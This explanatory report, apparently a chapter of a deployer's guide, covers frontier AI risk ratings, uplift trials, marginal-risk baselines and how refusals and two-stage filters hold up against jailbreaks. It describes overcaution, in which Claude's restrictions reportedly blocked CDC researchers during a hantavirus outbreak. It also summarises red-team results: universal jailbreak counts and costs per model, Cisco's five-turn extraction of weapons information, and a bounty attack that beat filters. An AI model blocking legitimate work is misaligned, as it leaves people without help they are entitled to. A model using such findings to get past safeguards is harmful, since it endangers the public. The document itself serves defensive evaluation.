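Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, that sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and for models in the red zone, development or deployment should be suspended. The boundary of the yellow zone works as an early warning, which OpenAI's two levels lack. The laboratory also considers the setting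 where people will use the model and who might attack it, so its zones are closer than OpenAI's levels to a rating of a feature.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover the developer's problem of rating a general-purpose model either, so the Act has separate rules for these models. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers who sign it agree to define risk tiers, decide in advance how much risk they will accept and keep a safety margin.

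OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies the code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each risk has three tiers except manipulation, which OpenAI argues is better addressed by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. For cybersecurity and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels. Tier 1 includes models that add little to public sources, so it in effect restores a level below High.

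This framework counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet OpenAI kept nearly the same descriptions of dangerous abilities for the upper tiers, without explaining why the same abilities should mark the boundary for such different amounts of harm.

The levels in these schemes share a vocabulary but measure different things:

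| Rating | What it measures | Does it count safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| "High" at OpenAI | What the model could enable | No |
| "High-risk" in the EU's AI Act | The kind of use the system is for | No |
| "Low" in an Anthropic Risk Report | The risk that remains | Yes |

The shop's assistant could run on a model with a High capability rating, fall outside the Act's high-risk uses and have a low residual risk, without any of these ratings contradicting the others.

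### Ratings given as a precaution

A developer often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to OpenAI, some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a good score on them doesn't establish that the model has it. For example, a model that can't answer questions about common laboratory mistakes probably can't guide a beginner through the work, but a model that answers them well may still fail to do so.

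By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Developers also have more powerful models by the time such trials end.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner create a biological threat, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. In February 2026 it took the same approach to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated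 as High in cybersecurity.

The policy makes sense when a mistaken High rating leads to some extra filtering and a missed one could contribute to mass deaths. But it makes the label less informative. "High" can mean that testers demonstrated the ability or that they couldn't rule it out, and a deployer has to read the accompanying report to know which. Precaution also becomes more burdensome at Critical, where the safeguards have to cover development as well as release.

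### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Critical rating began as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It tightened security and paused any internal work on the model if that work didn't meet the new requirements.

By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws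 in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Cyber ability is easier to demonstrate than biological ability because testers can let a model attack computers they control, but can't let it help a beginner make a real biological weapon. Even so, the published evidence doesn't fully settle whether the model meets the cyber threshold, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described only a few targets. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution.

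OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 despite its Critical rating, having concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one request in twelve for the filters and monitoring to handle. OpenAI also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

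### How much the frameworks oblige developers to do

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's framework obliges the company to do much less than it seems to. They examined which actions the April 2025 text requires, encourages or allows, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework calls for tests of only a small minority of those risks. They also concluded that it encourages the release of models with "medium" abilities and lets the chief executive release more dangerous ones.

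The narrow coverage is partly deliberate, because OpenAI reserves the framework for the most severe harms and handles others, such as political persuasion, through its usage policies. The criticism about the chief executive is harder to answer, because the framework lets OpenAI's leadership accept any residual risk and decide without the advisory group, which leaves the board as the main check. OpenAI also gives no figure for when safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced a risk.

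*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique of the same version, notes that the framework doesn't describe the ability tests in detail or specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. Instead, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

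Astra was a test of those passages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. The largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, but some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, it rated Astra Critical using the April 2025 thresholds and described the safeguards it considered sufficient, but did not mention a revised framework.

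OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by then. It also accepted a real burden, estimating that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But it wrote the standard for a Critical model while preparing to release one, and then decided that the model met it. This supports Coggins and colleagues' view that the published text left the most important decision open, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

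Developers have reasons for wanting such discretion. Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous in practice than it had expected, and a firm promise to stop at a threshold is hard to apply when no one can tell where it is. A single company might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its higher levels easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it set non-binding public goals and committed to grading its own progress.

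In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity on the day the policy changed, Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He correctly pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but a company that must publicly revise a promise faces consequences that a company with a non-binding goal avoids.

Discretion can also lead to more caution than a policy requires. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. The same post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. It also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe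 enough for a particular use.

These changes concern the process around the levels. OpenAI has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could show which models are generally more capable, but a shop would still need to know what each one could help an attacker do.

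### What a deployer can rely on

When the shop buys access to a model, the model's capability rating is the most useful of these levels for judging the effects of a jailbreak. OpenAI tests capability with refusals almost entirely removed, which is close to what a customer would have after getting past them. If the model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, the shop should assume that the model can give dangerous help.

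The absence of a High rating is much less reassuring for the shop, because the more likely harms for a retailer are fraud, harassment and the theft of customers' data, which are mostly not severe enough to meet the framework's threshold. The cheap models that suit a support chat may also not have been fully assessed themselves. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for smaller versions of a model already judged to be below High, unless it has reason to believe that their abilities have grown significantly.

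A residual-risk level such as Anthropic's "low" is closer to what the shop wants to know, but it applies to the shop's feature only if the same safeguards do. The shop should ask whether the developer's filters apply to the version it is buying, whether it can turn any of them off, and how account checks work. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from higher-risk accounts. If all the shop's customers reach the model through the shop's single account, the developer may be unable to tell one suspicious customer from thousands of honest ones.

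The tested version of a model can also be less restricted than the one customers use. OpenAI's published results for Astra on the V8 flaws came from a version with special access for cybersecurity work, and the standard version is more restricted. The shop's customers should therefore get less help than those results suggest, as long as the restrictions hold.

Developers assign all these levels themselves, and outside checks are only beginning. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The organisations will mainly study whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring works, so a shop may not learn much about deliberate misuse from their reports. Anthropic's policy requires external review of Risk Reports in certain circumstances, which didn't yet apply to its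 models in February 2026.

A deployer should also record which version of an assessment it used. OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's system card, the report that accompanies the model, twice in the month of release, and one update was an appendix about a new line of always-on agents. Ratings can also change. OpenAI reportedly changed GPT-5's, and Anthropic issued a correction in August 2026. A deployer that copied the original rating into its own records wouldn't learn of such a change unless someone was responsible for checking.

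## What misuse adds to what is already available

The second premise behind the shop's low rating is that misusing the assistant gives an attacker little that isn't available elsewhere. Testing this premise requires comparing what the attacker can do with and without the assistant.

Uplift is how far a model takes an attacker beyond the baseline, which is what they could already do with other tools, models and published information. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that, outside safety research, "uplift" also covers harmless gains in people's performance. Only help that an attacker can get counts towards the baseline. This includes answers from a rival chatbot that anybody can jailbreak, but not from one that reliably refuses to give them. The baseline therefore depends partly on other companies' safeguards, which the feature's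 developer doesn't control.

### Absolute and marginal risk

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as the difference from a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scammers sending fake delivery notices would cheat 120 of the shop's customers a year in a world without chatbots. The chatbots already available raise that to 200, and a jailbroken shop assistant would raise it to 202. The absolute risk would then be 202 victims a year, and the assistant's marginal risk, with the existing chatbots as the baseline, would be 2.

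The assessor could also use a baseline with no other chatbots. The assistant might then account for most of the 80 extra victims, because fraudsters could not switch to another one. Its marginal risk is therefore 2 extra victims or nearly 80, depending on the baseline.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the fraud example, the assistant increases fraud by only 1%, which is two people a year, while an assistant that doubled a harm that now happens once a century would add one case a century. Studies of uplift often report a multiple, so an assessor also needs to know how common success was without the model.

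### How researchers measure uplift

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common methods.

The easiest way to estimate what a new model adds is to compare it with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests than a model its developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that it poses no greater risk. This suits the weaker models that a shop might choose for a support chat, but any mistake in the judgement about the older model carries over to the new one.

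Developers can also test whether the model helps would-be attackers overcome a bottleneck, a missing ability that stops most of them. For example, if specialists think beginners fail because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. The result is useful only if the specialists have picked the right bottleneck.

The most direct method is to simulate a large part of an attack. Some people attempt the steps with the model and others without it, and researchers compare their success rates. In a randomised trial, the researchers choose at random who gets the model, so the groups should otherwise be similar.

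When nobody can safely carry out the task, experts grade written answers or plans instead, preferably without knowing which ones involved a model, but their grades are only opinions about what would work. OpenAI's 2024 study of written planning, with 100 participants, is an early example, but the model it tested is long out of date.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of physical laboratory work, held in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had leading models from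 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the language-model group than in the comparison group. The language-model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.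 Access could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore moderate evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

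The laboratory was also fully equipped, so the trial didn't test whether a language model would help someone obtain materials or set up a workspace. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

### Trials of computer work and written plans

Novices gained much more in a study of biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared 57 novices on eight sets of problems. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and over 17% for those with language models, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval around it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for one. Novices with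 models also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares this study with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The studies differ in other ways, such as how they scored success, but the explanation is plausible. It matters for the shop because a fraudster or hacker can do most of the work on a computer.

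Amazon ran a larger trial on written plans, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others began with a search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

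The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. They found material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then trained the model to address this and updated its content moderation, and the new version stayed below the thresholds when retested.

The trial also shows why grading a model's answers is a poor substitute for a comparison group. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans, yet Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in that area. An assessor who saw only these grades might have concluded that the model greatly helped attackers. However, nobody carried out any of the plans, and the company was testing its own model.

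### What these trials leave out

The trials are a poor guide to what skilled attackers could do, because the researchers deliberately recruited people without expertise. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can ask better questions and spot a model's mistakes, which a beginner may miss. A model that fails to get a beginner through a procedure might still save a trained biologist months. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, and they need less help, but one could do much more damage.

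The results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in the laboratory trial came out in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case. Uplift could grow even without better models, because people may get better at using them with practice. In the study of computer work, language models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could.

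Another objection is that an attacker may benefit more from a model's help with troubleshooting than from the facts it discloses. A web page can list the steps of a procedure, but it can't suggest what went wrong in a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this. When novices had access to language models, the share of responses in which they corrected a major error was 37 percentage points higher, but there was no significant difference in how often they did independent research. The 37-point estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 6 to 67 points.

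On one virology task, however, language models gave novices no advantage when everyone received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed much of the work of finding information. If so, finding information was a large part of the models' usefulness. The result is harder to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests. The laboratory participants also had eight weeks of help from language models, and very few finished.

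Still, to test the shop's premise, an assessor has to compare what a person achieves after a whole harmful conversation with what the same person would achieve without it. Finding each fact from the conversation somewhere on the web isn't enough to establish the premise. The shop's cap on messages helps here because it would interrupt someone who needed days of troubleshooting.

### A baseline that rises with each release

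In November 2026, the developer Reflection compared an early version of its model Beam against a baseline, Kimi K3, another company's model that was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one model or the other and had five hours to plan a dangerous piece of laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped them. But no one worked without a model, so the trial could not measure what either added to a web search. The sample was also too small for a statistically significant result.

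The comparison with Kimi K3 is relevant to whether Beam makes matters worse, but problems arise when every developer makes the same kind of comparison. In the fraud example, forty companies could each have released a chatbot that added two victims a year and called its contribution negligible, even though together they would have added 80 victims a year. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same danger, in which each model looks safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the use of successive open-weight releases as baselines a "slippery slope".

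Marginal figures can be even more misleading when several companies could each cause the same harm. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one of them stopped, so each developer could claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine operator could say that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

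Williams and colleagues also list three conditions that must hold for a company to weaken its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models. For scam messages, the first two conditions mostly hold, since anyone can find a free chatbot. The third may not hold, because a fraudster could write the message elsewhere and use the shop's assistant to learn how the shop words its real delivery notices.

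The objection has good replies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible. Blocking such information delays an attacker by only a few seconds and leaves honest customers without an answer. A rating also needs a reference point, because without one an assessor would have to rate a public library as dangerous for its chemistry books.

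A current baseline is right for deciding whether to block a particular answer, but judging how much risk AI has added overall requires a fixed baseline from before these models existed. An assessor can report risk against both baselines.

### No agreed baseline

Developers haven't settled on either approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes its members' positions as of June 2025.

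| Developer | Role of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compared a model without safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable ones, provided that overall risk did not meaningfully increase and its own safeguards remained stronger |
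| Google | Could adjust security for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had caused no severe harm |
| Meta | Looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other advanced models, could not achieve |
| Microsoft | Compared with available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Compared with other public research and existing tools |

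Some of these policies, including Anthropic's, have since changed. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's framework formally allows comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but a company that keeps to one may fall behind less careful rivals, and the standard does not account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects those changes but allows "risk creep", in which small increases in risk add up. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That would discourage companies from undercutting one another, but a careless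 developer could still lower the prevailing standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still listed the lack of a shared baseline among the field's difficulties.

### Checking the premise for one feature

The trials above concern weapons and laboratory biology, so they don't show how much the shop's assistant would help a fraudster. The shop could run a small comparison. Several testers would draft fake delivery notices using free chatbots, and several others would use the assistant with its safeguards off. A colleague would then grade the drafts without knowing which tool was used. This would give the shop some evidence, rather than a guess, about whether fraudsters can already get the same help from free chatbots. It wouldn't show how often real attackers succeed, which the shop can learn only from monitoring and reports of fraud.

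The shop should record which chatbots it used and when, because the baseline can fall as well as rise. If the free chatbots became much better at refusing to write scams, fraudsters would have more reason to try the shop's assistant, even though the shop had changed nothing.

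## How well refusals and filters resist jailbreaks

If a fraudster does try the shop's assistant, the low rating depends on its third premise, that refusals and filters stop most attempts at misuse. Two published tests of such defenses measured different things, so their results can both be correct despite being far apart. In one, attackers spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In the other, attackers took six hours to find one.

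### How the two safeguards divide the work

Refusal training changes the model itself, so every product built on the model starts with that training, even a support assistant whose deployer has added no protection. A filter adds a second check on requests the model would answer.

A developer can replace a filter without retraining the main model. After a jailbreak led to Claude Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter in about two weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the new filter blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time.

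A filter can also apply different limits to different customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes filters that block some biology and cybersecurity help that the model's training allows. OpenAI relaxes some of these limits for researchers it has vetted. Doing the same with refusal training would probably require a separate model for each group.

OpenAI's filters work in two stages. A fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that can reason about the content rates how dangerous the answer is and blocks it if the danger is above a certain level. For the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, OpenAI also uses filters that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. If the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text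 while another check runs.

The reason for having two stages is mostly to save compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A first filter that uses very little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second that uses more, and the system as a whole flagged only 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The first filter can be oversensitive because its false alarms trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

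### The cut-off and the safety margin

A filter scores each request or answer by how harmful it appears and blocks any that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. A lower cut-off stops more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests.

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly block honest people. In the invented example from earlier, the shop's assistant handles a million conversations a year, including 50 attempts at serious misuse. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of conversations, it would stop about 500 honest customers. Even if it also caught all 50 misusers, ten of every eleven blocked conversations would be harmless. An earlier version of Anthropic's filters refused 0.38% of real traffic, which for the shop would mean turning away about 3,800 customers.

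For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on a client's network, developing attacks from known flaws | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
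| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, teaching | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Anthropic calls the blocked part of the lower two categories the safety margin. The company deliberately sets the cut-off so that the filter blocks some requests that are probably harmless and lets through only those that look clearly safe. A harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will therefore still be blocked. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

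The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. An attacker who gets slightly past the cut-off gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway, and needs a stronger jailbreak to get help with ransomware. This makes sense, but Anthropic illustrates the margin with a diagram and gives no rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many additional harmful requests it stops.

The filter's scope matters more to the shop than its margin. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter doesn't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element. Anthropic has separate filters for some of the topics this one leaves out, but doesn't specify which. The shop could therefore buy access to one of the most heavily filtered models available and still have no filter against fake delivery notices.

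### What strict filters cost

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it improved the filter, and that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons.

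Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts and retrained the filter on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. People can now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but the filter still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

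A developer can get such a reduction by raising the cut-off, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a filter that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic describes the second approach and says that its new filter still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it doesn't publish the share of these requests missed before and after the change. A deployer therefore can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

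OpenAI's figures for refusal training show a trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering dangerous ones. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30% of harmless biology requests in a test set, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1%. Over the same period, the share of unsafe answers to the most dangerous biology requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. That looks like a reasonable exchange, especially as the filters provide a further check, but judging it requires both numbers. Scale AI, which produces the FORTRESS test of safeguards, notes that safety tests rarely measure wrongful refusals and unsafe answers together.

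Wrongly blocking a request can also endanger people. During an outbreak of hantavirus, which people catch from rodents, Claude's restrictions reportedly blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens. The Next Web reported this in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drawing on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, but didn't say how long the block lasted or whether it delayed the response to the outbreak.

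Developers have tried to make false positives less disruptive. Anthropic reroutes blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable Claude model, so most users still get an answer. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Both companies also give verified professionals fuller access. The shop can't verify its customers' professions, but it can pass a blocked conversation to a member of staff, who can tell a customer which cleaning products not to mix.

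A misuse rating doesn't include these costs, so a company that sets its filters only to get a low rating will tend to make them too strict. It should record both the rating and the number of harmless requests it blocks.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts and refusal training stops 95% of them, leaving 500 for a filter to check. If the filter also stops 95% of harmful attempts, and its failures are independent of the model's, 25 attempts get through. But if both safeguards fail on exactly the same requests, the filter stops none of the 500.

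An assessor who multiplies the two failure rates assumes that the layers fail independently, and that assumption can change the rating. With 50 serious attempts a year, the shop could expect one success every eight years if the layers fail independently, and two or three a year if they fail together. On Hall and Atherton's scale, the first is a low likelihood and the second a moderate one. For a high-impact harm, their matrix gives a low risk in the first case and a moderate risk in the second.

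Real safeguards fall between these extremes. OpenAI reports how many harmful examples its GPT-5.6 filters caught when they checked requests, when they checked answers, and overall. The overall figures are the highest, so they presumably count an example as caught if either check flagged it. If so, the actual misses can be compared with those expected from two independent checks.

| Area | Missed when checking requests | Missed when checking answers | Expected misses if independent | Actual misses overall |
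|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both areas, the combined checks missed about four times as many examples as independent checks would have. In cybersecurity, checking requests as well as answers made almost no difference. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so these aren't the miss rates for ordinary traffic. Two checks by the same filters are also more likely to fail together than a filter and a model's refusals. Still, the results show that multiplying the checks' separate miss rates can greatly understate how many examples get past both.

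Developers try to build safeguards that don't all fail on the same requests, which is why OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its filters. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters that read text with one that reads the main model's activations. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, scores from the activation filter and a text filter were less correlated than scores from two text filters. Combining the two kinds stopped more attacks than combining two text filters. A company choosing a second safeguard should therefore prefer one that works differently from the first, even if it is no more accurate by itself.

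However, an attacker can keep changing a request in search of a case where two safeguards fail together, even if those safeguards fail independently on a fixed set of harmful requests.

### What the tests found

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, includes a jailbreak test in its AILuminate benchmark. The test grades a model's safety under ordinary use, then again under publicly known jailbreaks, and MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap. None of the 39 models tested did as well under attack as in the ordinary test, so a company can't use an ordinary safety grade as evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. The size of the gap is more informative than its existence, because people design jailbreaks to make models behave worse.

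*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Californian non-profit research group FAR.AI, compared how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks in July 2026. The researchers built attacks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, then 500 put together by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

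| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For the two stronger models, they are statistical lower limits because the researchers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could measure. Results also varied by subject area. The researchers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none in biology, where they found ten for its predecessor. An assessor should therefore check the results for the area that matters to the product rather than rely on a model's total.

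The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that passes may still be vulnerable to better attacks, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Models that fail are vulnerable to attacks that their competitors already stop.

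Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in multi-turn conversations. Its attacks succeeded in 8% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and its researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The Next Web doesn't report what Cisco counted as success or which model had which rate. The range is good evidence that models differ greatly, but the shop can't infer anything from it about the model it uses.

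In the longest test with human attackers, Anthropic offered to pay people who could get past the filters protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, reached that level of detail on more than five questions.

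Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust system they tested, but one serious failure in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to establish that. Attackers found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts on the previous version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one failure or none about half the time. The efficiency gain is better established, since the new filters needed about an eighth of the computing power.

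Failing to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. The paid participants didn't find one for the previous version either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and, according to the paper, substantial effort.

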